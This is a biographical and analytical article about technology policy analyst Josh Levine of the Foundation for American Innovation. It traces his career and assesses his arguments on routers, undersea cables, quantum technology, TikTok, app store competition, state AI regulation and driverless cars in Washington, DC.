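# Josh Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation: career and policy views

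## Career, from Tulane to director at FAI

Joshua Levine, who also publishes as Josh Levine, is an American technology policy analyst. He is Director of Technology and Statecraft at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a center-right technology think tank in Washington, DC. He writes opinion articles and policy papers, and files public comments with federal agencies on rules and programs.

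George Mason University's short biography, *Joshua Levine*, lists his fields as digital competition and interoperability, online expression, and emerging technologies. Digital competition means rivalry among online platforms, app stores, devices and AI firms, and the policies meant to protect it. Many of those policies are part of antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and mergers or agreements that suppress competition. Interoperability is the ability of products from different companies to work together and exchange data, as email services do. His writing on artificial intelligence often concerns training data, the text, images and other material from which an AI model learns.

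### Education and early posts

Levine graduated from Tulane University in New Orleans in May 2021 with a BA in political economy, according to *Joshua Levine*, a biography from his former employer, the American Action Forum. He also interned at the technology center of the Pelican Institute for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Louisiana, though the biography doesn't give the dates. State Policy Network's *Week in Review* (2025) included the institute's finding that competition and innovation are essential to fast and accessible internet service.

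He next worked as an outreach associate at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. He then became a technology and innovation policy analyst at the American Action Forum (AAF), a center-right institute that publishes economic analysis of pending bills and regulations. He had probably joined by July 2022, when AAF uploaded his portrait. AAF's biography listed telecommunications first among his subjects. His later biographies describe the job as work on competition in digital markets, data privacy and AI, which is closer to what he went on to do.

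Levine moved from AAF to FAI in early 2024. His last listed item at AAF, a comment on AI standards written with Danny Doherty, is dated February 2. His first article listed in Foundation for American Innovation's *Joshua Levine* (2024), on the TikTok divestiture bill, is dated March 12, so he most likely changed jobs between those dates. FAI hired him as Manager of Technology Policy to support its research on competition policy and emerging technologies, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q1 2024* (2024). FAI had changed its name from Lincoln Network in April 2023, as it announced in Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023), so Levine never worked there under the old name.

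Levine was still Manager of Technology Policy in September 2024, when he used that title to sign an article for the trade publication Broadband Breakfast. Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update, Q1 2025* (2025) lists him as a research fellow, a title he kept through the end of the year. In its first update of 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) called him Director of Technology and Statecraft. The same update lists Luke Hogg, a frequent co-author and FAI's former director of tech and telecom policy, as a senior fellow. Levine was still listed as director in the update for the second quarter of 2026, the latest that FAI had posted by late November.

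Some online pages on Levine still list old titles. The Federalist Society's page lists him as Manager of Technology Policy and Lawfare's lists him as a research fellow, while Tech Policy Press's page has his current title.

### FAI, its money and its rule on disagreement

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) says it began in Silicon Valley in 2014. Its stated aim is to bring technologists and policymakers closer together, so that officials understand new technology and founders understand government. Levine directs its technology and statecraft program, one of five areas of work; the others are frontier AI, governance, energy and infrastructure, and science. FAI is a charity that does research and education, and it leaves lobbying to a sister organization, FAI Action, which it launched in March 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025) reported that its headcount nearly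 tripled that year.

FAI names many of its supporters. They include conservative and libertarian funders such as the Sarah Scaife Foundation, the Bradley Foundation and Stand Together Trust, as well as the Hewlett and Packard foundations. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both finance work on the risks of advanced AI, are also listed. Companies that have supported FAI or sponsored its events include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, the robotaxi operator Waymo, and Yelp and DuckDuckGo, two long-standing critics of Google. Several of these companies have a financial interest in issues Levine writes about, though not always on the same side. The list gives no amounts and some individual donors remain anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how much of FAI's funding comes from any one interest. FAI refuses money from foreign governments and from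 entities with substantial ties to countries that the United States lists as foreign adversaries. It gives TikTok, Huawei, Tencent and DJI as examples of such entities.

FAI has what it calls an open voice policy, which lets staff hold their own views, endorse positions and disagree with one another in public, as long as this is consistent with the organization's work, values and mission. FAI therefore generally takes no institutional positions, so a colleague's article is poor evidence of what Levine thinks, even if he writes about the same subject.

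### Routers

Levine continued to work on telecommunications, the subject AAF had listed first for him, at FAI, but increasingly as a question of national security. *Into the Breach*, an April 2024 article in The National Interest, dealt with routers, the devices that direct data traffic within and between networks. Levine argued that any Chinese-made device could be used for espionage, because Chinese law requires domestic firms to assist the state in national security operations and sets no limit on what that assistance may involve. Congress and federal agencies had already acted on similar grounds against the telecom suppliers Huawei and ZTE and the drone maker DJI, and Levine presented routers as the next weak link.

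He offered evidence about both TP-Link and American equipment. TP-Link is a brand with Chinese origins that American retailers sell widely and that the Defense Department and NASA had bought. Researchers had found malicious code designed for the firmware of TP-Link routers that hackers backed by the Chinese state could use in Europe, and a federal database listed hundreds of flaws in the company's products. Hackers linked to the Chinese state had also used outdated Cisco and Netgear devices, both American brands, to break into routers connected to US energy, water, transportation and communications systems.

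Levine's main proposal was to pass the ROUTERS Act, a modest bill directing the Commerce Department to study the security risks of consumer routers and modems from companies under the control of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The study would not have covered the old Cisco and Netgear machines he cited as evidence. To address that gap, he also backed a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) plan for security labels on connected devices, which could steer buyers away from vulnerable products of any origin. After the House passed the bill, Levine (2024), in *The ROUTERS Act Outlines the Path to Greater Digital Security*, urged the Senate to pass it too and to put one Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in charge of the study. He argued that the agency already handled both the economic and the security sides of internet policy. He did not call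 for a ban in either article. The study was meant to give Congress a record for deciding whether to legislate further.

Federal officials later went further and proposed banning TP-Link's products. KrebsOnSecurity's *Drilling Down on Uncle Sam's Proposed TP-Link Ban* (2025) covers the proposal and the arguments against it. TP-Link calls itself a US company committed to secure products. Internet providers give its routers to customers because they are considerably cheaper than comparable models and earn excellent performance ratings, and a ban would remove that option. Levine's count of flaws is also weaker evidence than it looks, because he gave no comparable figure for other brands and popular products attract more scrutiny. Later evidence does support him on the general threat. A joint government advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025),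 describes Chinese state hackers operating in telecommunications, government, transportation and military networks. However, the hackers focused on telecom carriers' large routers, while the ROUTERS Act concerned home routers.

### Submarine cables

In 2025 Levine turned to undersea cables, which carry almost all data traffic between continents. A company that wants to land one in the United States needs a license from the FCC, and when the commission reviewed its licensing rules, Levine submitted a comment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary, he asked for simpler requirements to speed up licensing and for better information sharing within the government. He also wrote about cables for The National Interest, in "Securing America's Digital Lifelines" and in an article with Edward Cimerman on how to improve American capacity to repair damaged cables, which requires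 specialized ships.

FAI describes his position as a case for building cables faster, above all with potential allies and in contested regions such as the Pacific, where Chinese firms have been extending their own networks. In the router articles he wanted the government to examine foreign hardware more closely, whereas here he wanted it to approve projects sooner. Concern about China connects the two positions, since slow licensing creates its own security risk if Chinese companies will build the cables that American companies do not. But security review is one reason licensing takes time. Better information sharing among agencies could remove duplicate questions, but they would still need to check who owns a cable and where it lands.

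### Quantum technology

Levine's largest step beyond telecommunications was a four-part series on quantum technology that began in October 2025 in War on the Rocks, a national security publication. He wrote it with Prineha Narang, a quantum scientist and UCLA professor who had joined FAI as a non-resident fellow that summer. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 at once. A large, reliable quantum computer would solve certain problems, such as breaking common encryption, far faster than any ordinary computer.

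In passages of the opening article that FAI reprinted in *Welcome to the Quantum Moment* (2026), Levine and Narang called quantum a "winner-take-all competition" that would settle the distribution of global power for a century. They also warned that American ownership of a company does not guarantee American control of what it makes, citing Apple's dependence on Chinese factories. In the second article, they reviewed the components and materials that quantum machines need and argued that supply gaps would decide whether makers could go from tens of machines a year to thousands. They wanted purchasing decisions, factory investment and regulatory reform that the government could carry out within 18 to 24 months.

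The third part of *Igniting the American Quantum Economy* (Narang and Levine, 2025) has the most policy detail and begins with export controls. In September 2024 the Commerce Department began to require licenses for the export of quantum computers above certain thresholds of size and stability. An industry consortium complained that the rule left unclear which systems it covered and how it treated machines that customers use through the cloud. Narang and Levine argued that such vagueness leads cautious firms to give up legitimate work with allied researchers, while bolder firms read the rule loosely and trust that regulators lack the technical staff to object. They found a similar flaw in the rule's reporting requirement, which covered newly hired foreign nationals from countries of concern but not existing employees. A company could reduce its paperwork by hiring fewer of them and still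 ignore any risk it already had. They proposed disclosure of everyone with access, followed by case-by-case measures.

Narang and Levine then turned to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign stakes in American companies. They reported that it investigated 55 percent of the transactions referred to it in 2024 and that only one ended in cancellation. Long reviews hurt startups, which cannot wait for money. They proposed 30-day reviews for investors from allied countries, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and categorical restrictions on Chinese-affiliated investors in quantum companies. The single cancellation is weaker evidence of wasted scrutiny than it seems, because companies can accept conditions or withdraw before a refusal. A bar on Chinese investors would also do little about licensing deals and third-country partnerships, two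 of the routes by which Narang and Levine say Chinese entities already avoid review.

The article's case for jobs has a similar weakness. Narang and Levine cited an industry projection of 250,000 quantum jobs by 2030 and noted that more than half of quantum jobs need no advanced degree. They also reported that job postings had risen only 4.4 percent in the year to April 2025 and had dropped 13.9 percent in the latest month, figures that are hard to reconcile with the projection. In May 2026, FAI repeated the projection as fact, saying the industry "will need" those workers.

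Narang has a financial interest in the field as an operating partner at DCVC, an investment fund with holdings in quantum companies. The authors disclosed this in the article and told readers that they had "skin in the game."

### FAI's claims of influence

FAI's quarterly updates to friends and donors regularly match new policies with its staff's writings. At the end of 2025, FAI cited Levine's work on cables and said that the annual defense authorization act "makes progress on this front." The act directs the US International Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that finances projects abroad, to consider support for undersea cables. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, FAI said that a House committee report "reflects" his warnings. In the report, the committee encouraged the same agency to prioritize cable financing in the Indo-Pacific. FAI also welcomed a bill to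 allow driverless taxis in Washington, DC, after an article in which Levine blamed their delay on misguided concerns, special interests and bureaucratic procedure. The update did not mention that Waymo is one of FAI's corporate supporters.

On May 21, 2026, the White House and the Commerce Department announced investments of $2.013 billion in seven quantum computing companies and two domestic quantum foundries. FAI said the same day that the deals validated the case it had made since the War on the Rocks series.

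The claim of validation is only partly true. The series called for urgent investment in manufacturing, but Narang and Levine had also criticized the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidized semiconductor plants, for giving large amounts of capital to favored companies while ignoring limits on supply. They wanted policymakers to concentrate on a permissive regulatory environment, and wrote that "we have the research lead, the capital, and the talent pipeline." Federal stakes in nine chosen businesses do not obviously fit that advice.

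The timing makes it less likely that Levine had a large influence. The third article noted that the Trump administration was reportedly interested in direct investment in quantum companies, so the idea was already circulating before the series was finished. Others were also pressing for public support. In April, six months before the series, Microsoft's *Investing in American leadership in quantum technology* (2025) urged the country to invest in the field. *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (Vidal Bustamante and Burke, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, covered the same supply chains two months before the deals. Router policy also had powerful supporters in Congress, where the leaders of the House select committee on China called for an investigation of TP-Link in August 2024.

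No known independent account credits Levine with the cable provisions, the quantum investment or the taxi bill. Officials may have read his work and found it useful without crediting him, as they do with many analysts. The public evidence shows only that he argued for some of these things before they happened.

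## Competition, app stores and platform regulation

Levine wants digital markets to stay open to new companies, but he distrusts broad regulatory power as a way to keep them open. In 2024 he worried mainly about the federal government writing rules for digital products. By 2026 he was paying more attention to the rules that Apple and Google impose on every company that needs to reach smartphone users.

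### Privacy rules and the FTC

Around the time Levine joined AAF, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, was considering broad rules on how companies collect and use personal data. AAF opposed the rules in an October 2022 filing, *Commercial Surveillance ANPRM* (American Action Forum, 2022). AAF wanted the FTC to keep bringing cases against individual companies, because Congress had allowed the agency to write rules only against practices whose harm to consumers is substantial, hard to avoid and greater than the benefits. AAF thought most of the harm came from poor data security rather than data collection itself.

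AAF also warned that privacy rules can protect the largest companies. It cited research showing that after the EU's broad privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect, the number of new apps and technology firms fell by 47.2 percent and the market for web technology services became more concentrated around Google. AAF also objected to a possible ban on combining a service such as search with targeted advertising, which it considered an antitrust rule in disguise. It preferred the consumer welfare standard, which weighs a practice's harms to consumers against its benefits to them and does not treat a company's size as a harm.

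The filing has no named author, so it shows AAF's position and not necessarily Levine's. It is not enough to show whether his own view changed when he moved to FAI, but his first article on the subject there closely matched AAF's position.

That article, *Don't Make the FTC the Digital Regulator* (RealClearMarkets, 2024), criticized the American Privacy Rights Act, a national privacy bill. The bill would have let the FTC write binding rules in four areas and issue guidance in nine more. Levine argued that this work would take staff away from enforcing existing law at an agency that had already lost many career employees under its chair, Lina Khan. He also objected to giving the FTC influence over how companies design products. Large companies would have had to assess the effects of their algorithms and report to the agency, a requirement Levine called "regulation by raised eyebrow" and thought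 created a presumption that new technology was harmful.

His main example was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, under which the FTC regulates how data is collected from children under 13. Levine said that compliance costs had driven companies and individual creators away from making products for children, and that the rules had still failed to protect children's data. He gave no figures for the lost products, and the failure to protect data could equally be a reason for stricter rules. Congress could also address the complaint about staff time with a larger budget, as AAF had suggested in 2022.

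Levine agreed that the country needed consistent privacy rules. But he opposed the bill, even though it would have given the FTC much of the clear authority that AAF had said Congress could grant if it wanted the agency to run a full privacy regime. He objected to delegating that authority at all, whoever approved it.

### TikTok

In March 2024, Levine backed a much blunter intervention against a Chinese-owned platform, a bill that required ByteDance to sell TikTok to a buyer outside the control of a foreign adversary or lose access to the US market. In *TikTok Divestiture Bill Balances National Security and Competition* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), he argued that a sale would end the Chinese Communist Party's potential influence over the app and preserve a strong rival to Meta and to Alphabet, which owns YouTube.

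Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok as president, now opposed the bill because he thought it would strengthen Facebook. Levine called the concern reasonable but said a sale would address it. He said Microsoft, Oracle and former Activision chief executive Bobby Kotick had shown interest, and he expected regulators to stop Meta or Alphabet from buying the app. He added that a new owner might even make TikTok more popular, since its downloads had dipped after Trump's attempted ban in 2020 and after congressional hearings in 2023.

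Levine's competition argument works only if TikTok is sold, since a ban would have sent its users to the companies he wanted it to challenge. He noted that Beijing had said it would block a sale, and argued that this would strengthen the security case. AEI, a conservative think tank, published a warning that the bill's supporters were playing down the ban it could lead to and the speech of 170 million American users. A contributor to LPE Project's *Six Reactions to the Proposed TikTok Ban* objected that Congress had not shown any danger unique to TikTok, other than its competition with American firms.

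TikTok's defenders also called the bill a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the Constitution forbids. Levine responded in *Is the TikTok Bill a Bill of Attainder?* (Federalist Society, April 2024). Courts ask whether a law singles someone out and whether it punishes them. He contrasted the bill with *United States v. Lovett*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of particular federal employees over their past Communist ties. He argued that the TikTok bill's penalties would apply only after about six months, that the companies could go to court, and that the bill's purpose was to prevent future harm. Courts had accepted that purpose when Huawei and the Russian security company Kaspersky challenged their exclusion from federal contracts.

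His claim that the bill applied generally to platforms controlled by adversary governments was weaker. The Conversation's *TikTok law threatening a ban if the app isn't sold* explains that the final law names TikTok and ByteDance, while other foreign-owned apps fall under the sale requirement only if the president finds that they pose a significant threat. On the argument that mattered, about punishment, Check (2024), a government cybersecurity lawyer writing in a Tulane law journal, reached the same conclusion as Levine. But according to Techdirt's *TikTok Dances Into Court, Slams Ban As Unconstitutional*, about 70 percent of the legal experts its writer had consulted thought the law unconstitutional for one reason or another.

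TikTok's May 2024 lawsuit included the attainder claim. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that claim in December, as Levine had predicted. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free speech challenge without ruling on attainder. Sharp (2026), in the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the justices should have applied the most rigorous scrutiny instead of deferring to the government on national security.

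After returning to office, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. Schutzen recounts in *TikTok on the Clock* that TikTok avoided a nationwide ban through a restructuring deal announced in early 2026. Oracle was among the new investors, and ByteDance kept a minority stake. Levine was right that a buyer existed and that TikTok could survive as a competitor to Meta. But the deal came almost two years after he wrote, not within the 165 days he had described, and only because Trump declined to enforce the ban in the meantime.

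### The mobile trilemma

Levine's most developed work on competition is the mobile trilemma, the claim that policies favoring one of privacy, security and integration in smartphones often constrain the others. He and Luke Hogg proposed it in April 2026 in *The Mobile Trilemma* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), and Levine explained it two weeks later in Tech Policy Press, in *Introducing the Mobile Trilemma* (Levine, 2026). The subtitle of *The Mobile Trilemma* lists innovation instead of integration. Levine and Hogg treat innovation as one of the benefits they expect when companies can compete on all three parts of the trilemma.

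Levine uses examples to show what he means by privacy, security and integration. Privacy covers how much personal data apps and companies can get, and how much say users have over it. Security is protection against malicious software, fraud and tampering. Integration is how closely an app, accessory or service can work with the phone's hardware, its operating system and other products, so it includes interoperability.

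The idea is adapted from a trilemma in economics, which Maurice Obstfeld and Alan Taylor have studied. A country cannot fix its exchange rate, let capital cross its borders freely and set its own interest rates all at once. "Trilemma" is a strong word for the mobile version, which is a looser list of common tradeoffs. Levine says only that promoting one goal will frequently fail to help the others or will harm them, and some of his examples advance two goals together. For instance, Apple and Google both let users give an app a few chosen photos instead of the whole library, which improves privacy while the app still works.

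The more useful part of the framework concerns who makes the tradeoffs among privacy, security and integration. Apple and Google control the operating systems and also sell apps and services that run on them. They can keep the best combination of the three for their own products, leave rivals with a worse one, and defend the difference as a safety measure. Levine and Hogg want what they call bounded openness, which would let outside companies compete on all three goals within technical limits that protect users.

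They consider browsers the easiest case. A browser engine is the software that turns a web page's code into what the user sees. Apple has required every iPhone browser to use Apple's engine, WebKit, so a rival browser is largely Safari with a different appearance. Apple says this protects privacy and security, but Levine finds the evidence thin. He says that WebKit has been slower than its competitors to add new features, including some that would protect users, and that iPhone security did not noticeably worsen after the EU required Apple to allow other engines. He gives no figure for how many Europeans use browsers with other engines, and if few do, the absence of harm is weak evidence that those engines are safe.

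Privacy rules can also give a company an advantage over its competitors. In 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps, which made advertisers depend more on Apple's own tools for measuring whether ads worked. Levine cites research that found a 21 percent drop in advertising revenue for app developers in Europe, and notes that France and Italy have fined Apple over the policy. But a rule that lets people refuse tracking should reduce revenue from tracking, so the 21 percent drop doesn't show that Apple acted unfairly. The fines are stronger evidence that it did. Brookings' *The Open App Markets bill moves out of the Senate Judiciary Committee* describes the rule as a powerful privacy feature, one that Facebook expected to cost it $10 billion in 2022. Facebook's owner, Meta, is among FAI's corporate supporters.

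### Opening the iPhone to another store

App stores involve harder choices. Suppose a games company wants to run its own store on the iPhone. Integration improves if the store can install and update apps as smoothly as Apple's does. Developers also gain a way around Apple's payment system. Security may weaken, because Apple no longer decides which apps reach the phone, and criminals can set up stores too. Privacy may weaken if the new store is less strict about what apps do with personal data. Someone must also take over the refunds, parental controls and disputes that Apple's store now handles.

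Apple could reject a rival app store, which would protect users from harmful stores but also shield Apple from competition. It could also allow the store but add warnings and extra steps that its own store does not face. Levine uses Google to show that the second approach can suppress competition almost as well. Android lets users install apps from outside the official store (sideloading), yet a jury in *Epic Games v. Google* found that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly through technical restrictions and contracts that favored its own store. An appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025.

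Levine also accepts part of Apple's defense. Data from companies that manage employees' phones show more malware on Android devices than on iPhones. In an article on a bill to open the app stores, Brookings also conceded that Apple's ban on sideloading had made its system demonstrably more secure.

The paper draws four conditions from this. Basic safety checks should follow an app through whichever store distributes it. Outside stores should have the same technical functions as the official one. Users should be able to choose how they pay, with minimum consumer protections attached. Platforms should enforce privacy and security rules honestly, without using them to exclude rivals. Under these conditions, Apple could still have the games company's apps checked for malicious code, but could not make their updates slower than those from Apple's own store.

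They apply similar thinking to application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which an app uses a phone's functions. Another company's smartwatch may need an API to show messages, and a bank needs one to let customers pay by tapping the phone. Levine wants rivals to have access to such functions but not to unlimited data, with stricter conditions for sensitive functions such as payments and sensors that run in the background. He cites as a success the European Commission's July 2024 decision to make Apple's promise to open tap-to-pay to competitors legally binding, which did not treat openness as inherently unsafe.

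### Pretext and mandates

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets obligations in advance for the largest platforms. For example, it requires Apple to allow outside app stores and browser engines. Supporters of the DMA and similar American bills argue that platforms use security as a pretext for excluding rivals. The economist Fiona Scott Morton (2023) told a Senate committee that dominant platforms exploit consumer habits and weak antitrust enforcement to keep their power, and that rival app stores with equal access would lower prices and help innovation. In February 2023 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that Levine wanted to run the router study, described Apple and Google as gatekeepers that control and restrict how apps reach users, but also recognized benefits in their app stores.

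Levine largely agrees about the pretext. Supporters of a mandate could still object that his framework makes pretext hard to prove, because it is built on tradeoffs and so lets Apple present almost any restriction as a reasonable one. His best reply is that rules are suspect when they are stricter for rivals than for the platform's own products. That test would identify unequal treatment, but not the problem with a rule like the WebKit requirement, which also applies to Apple's browser and doesn't disadvantage Apple.

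Two bills in Congress would regulate app stores and large platforms. The Open App Markets Act would protect sideloading, outside app stores and other payment systems while adding privacy and security safeguards, according to Senator Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Blumenthal, Lee, Klobuchar, and Durbin Introduce Bipartisan Antitrust Bill*. Epic Games and Spotify, which would gain from it, have endorsed it. The broader American Innovation and Choice Online Act, reintroduced in June 2026, would restrict how Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft favor their own products. Opponents say in ITIF's *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) that it copies the EU's Digital Markets Act and covers companies without proof that they hold market power. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp similarly objects that the bill singles out a few companies without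 the usual reasoning of antitrust law.

Levine's conditions for app stores resemble the Open App Markets Act, but his article endorses neither bill. He also doesn't say who should enforce the conditions. To require equal technical functions, somebody would have to decide which functions count and revise the list as phones change. That is close to the power over product design that he did not want the FTC to have in 2024. The alternative, bringing cases one at a time, fits his earlier preference and produced both the Epic verdict and the tap-to-pay commitments. However, Epic sued in 2020 and waited almost five years for the appeals court's decision.

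The DMA has not ended such disputes either. Chilson (2026) notes in testimony to a House committee that the European Commission found Apple and Meta in breach in April 2025. Apple had restricted developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, which Levine also criticizes. His use of European evidence suggests some change since 2024, when he cited EU regulation only as a warning. But he was writing about privacy law then, and he and Hogg still judge success by consumer welfare, which they define broadly as choice, innovation and trust.

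### Competition in AI

Levine and Hogg expect the same control over phones to affect AI companies. The WebKit requirement limits how new browsers with built-in AI can differ, and Levine points out that AI assistants still reach people largely through the existing mobile systems. Even a company with an excellent AI model can therefore depend on Apple or Google for access to a user's messages, microphone or screen.

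In early 2026, Levine moderated a panel on AI and competition at the America First Antitrust Forum. The forum was hosted by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group that has endorsed the Open App Markets Act. The Foundation for American Innovation announced his role but did not report his remarks, and moderating the panel does not imply that he agrees with the group.

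## State and local rules for AI

In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, his fullest argument about AI regulation, Levine says states and cities should be slow to regulate AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the paper on June 10, 2025.

### The opportunity cost argument

Opportunity cost is what people give up by choosing one course over another. Levine's example is a company with a limited research budget, which must give up some projects to fund others. He applies the idea to regulation. In the short run, a rule takes government money to administer and reduces what businesses produce. In the long run, it also prevents some products and inventions from appearing. Lawmakers can easily overlook these long-run losses because they can't see products that were never made.

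He thinks this cost is especially high for AI because it is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity, which improves many industries and leads to further inventions. A rule about AI models can therefore affect drug research, tutoring and factories at once, including uses its drafters never considered. His main example is advanced manufacturing. If a factory needed approval each time it changed a model or gave it a new task, it would lose some of the speed and savings it bought the software for.

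Levine worries that a strict AI law in California can determine what people in smaller states get to use, because companies tend to design products for the largest markets. Critics call this the Sacramento effect. He also doubts that states have enough technical staff to enforce complicated AI laws. He expects large AI companies to gain from mandatory audits and impact assessments, because they can afford compliance teams and startups often can't. He sees this as a form of regulatory capture, in which regulators end up serving an industry instead of the public.

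The Sacramento effect is hard to reconcile with Levine's complaint that differing state laws leave developers uncertain. If companies build everything to California's standard, they face one strict rule instead of fifty different ones. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would end the uncertainty, but a strict federal law would bind small states as tightly as California's does. The evidence for capture is also thin. To support his point about the advantage of compliance teams, Levine cites a post by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

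### Colorado and Utah

Levine sorts state AI laws into studies, liability for AI-generated content, and regulation of AI models. By May 2024, 28 states had passed laws to study AI, and he approves of such studies because they can show whether a new rule is necessary. Eighteen states had made it a crime to create nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and 14 had laws on deepfakes in elections. He accepts the aim of these laws but warns that broader ones could restrict speech, and he suggests that a uniform national definition would make offenders easier to punish. The paper does not mention the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, a law on intimate deepfakes that Congress had just passed.

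Levine considers model regulation the greatest danger, citing Colorado's 2024 AI act. He says it follows the precautionary principle, which holds a technology back until its safety has been shown. Governor Jared Polis worried that the act would deter an important industry, and dozens of small Colorado companies complained about it. But "precautionary" is too strong a label. As passed, the act required developers and users of AI in major decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess the risks. It did not require anyone to prove a system safe before selling it.

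Levine prefers Utah's approach. The state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act clarifies how existing law applies to AI in licensed professions, directs officials to study how people in the state use the technology, and lets companies apply to join a regulatory sandbox, where they get relief from particular rules while testing a product under official observation. Levine likes sandboxes because companies can try things with less legal risk and officials can find gaps in the law as they appear. But sandboxes need officials who understand the products, and Levine says governments often lack such officials.

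Levine wants every state to begin with its existing laws. Lawmakers should find out what those laws cover, where AI could solve local problems, where it will cause the most disruption, and which of these matters a state is better placed to handle than Congress. They could also remove obstacles they control, such as land-use rules that make data centers expensive to build. Levine writes that oversight and transparency can be important tools, and that people should be as skeptical of the risks of regulation as of the risks of technology.

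### The evidence

Levine reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024 and that fewer than 100 became law. The notes to the Cato Institute (2025) edition cite a consulting firm's newsletter of September 9, 2024, for the first number and a study from June 2024 for the second, so neither source could cover the whole year. The pace has since increased. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, report more than 1,000 bills in the first five months of 2025.

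The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on developers. By Levine's figures, fewer than one in six passed, and many of those set up studies, which he favors, or punished deepfakes, which he mostly accepts. He names only two enacted laws on AI models. He likes Utah's, and Colorado's is the only enacted law he clearly treats as a threat.

Levine's evidence that regulation harms the technology industry comes mainly from Europe. He says that the top seven US technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the EU's top seven, that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology firms are American and only three are European, and that American startups received 165 percent more venture capital than European ones in 2023. He calls the EU's approach to regulation "a key culprit."

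These figures cannot show how much of the gap regulation caused. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were founded decades before the EU's AI Act and were already giants when its privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. The United States also has deeper capital markets and a large home market with one main language. And European rules apply to American companies when they sell in Europe, so comparing companies by headquarters does not separate regulated firms from unregulated ones. A useful test would compare similar products before and after a rule took effect. Levine cites one such study, on apps that disappeared or never appeared after the GDPR, and it is much better evidence than the market values. But it concerns a privacy law, so it provides little evidence of what an audit rule for AI would cost.

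The paper's forecast of AI's benefits is also imprecise. Levine writes that financial institutions expect AI to raise global GDP by 2 to 10 percent "in the next few years," which he concedes is very optimistic. In his American Action Forum comment on AI standards the year before, he had written that one of these forecasts, a 7 percent gain, covered ten years.

Levine's largest omission is any estimate of the fraud, discrimination or injuries that AI rules might prevent. He also doesn't estimate what any state law has cost. Going without a rule has an opportunity cost too, such as the sales that honest companies lose when customers don't trust AI products. His argument is a good reason for lawmakers to look for hidden costs, but it isn't enough to judge whether a particular law is worth having.

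### Driverless cars in Washington, DC

In an April 2026 article for City Journal, Levine estimated that Waymo's driverless cars could have prevented 11 road deaths in Washington, DC, if the city had allowed them from the start of 2023. Washington had legalized self-driving cars in 2012, and Waymo had been testing there since April 2024, but the city still required a person in the car.

Council members said they were waiting for a report from the city's transportation department. Levine argued that the law did not make driverless service depend on the report, and that the safety worries of Janeese Lewis George, a council member running for mayor, were "self-serving" because a transit union opposed to driverless cars had endorsed her. The endorsement doesn't prove that her concern was insincere. His better point was that the opponents had set no standard that Waymo could meet, so their caution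 could continue indefinitely. The council was not solely responsible for the delay, however. Charles Allen, who chairs its transportation committee, told Axios in *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025) that the mayor was withholding permits for driverless testing. Levine also called the report five and a half years overdue, but he gives its deadline as September 2021, which would make it about four and a half years late.

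The estimate of 11 deaths relies on data from Thomas Hochman, whom Levine calls a policy researcher without saying that he works at FAI. In his *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, Hochman applies an 85 percent reduction in injury crashes to deaths and assumes that robotaxis would account for 10 percent of driving. For the 135 deaths since January 2023, this gives 135 × 0.85 × 0.10, or about 11. Robotaxis would have needed that 10 percent share from January 2023, more than a year before Waymo's cars began testing in the city. All ride-hailing makes up about 7 percent of driving in the city center. The dashboard also shows that traffic deaths fell from 52 in 2024 to 25 in 2025, so Levine's reference to a "recent surge" is out of date.

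Levine also overstated Waymo's safety record. He wrote that its cars had 96 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers. According to the dashboard, that figure is for crashes at intersections, and the reduction for all injury crashes was 85 percent over 7.1 million miles and 79 percent over a later 56.7 million. Both figures support his general claim. Over the 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars also had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse.

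Crash rates don't measure every risk to the public. In July 2026 the head of the federal road safety agency told developers that the agency had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Dorf on Law (2026). In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure, though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. A city could reasonably require Waymo to fix such problems first, but it would then need to define what counts as fixed, as Levine had asked Washington to do. Allen has since introduced the driverless taxi bill that FAI welcomed.

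### The case for state laws

Levine discussed his paper at a Cato forum on June 12, 2025, with Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy. No published summary of her remarks is known. In a later presentation, *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, Rice and Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills and passed very few, so states were making most of the law. Defenders of state laws begin from the same fact, though Rice and Zweifel-Keegan were describing state regulation rather than defending it.

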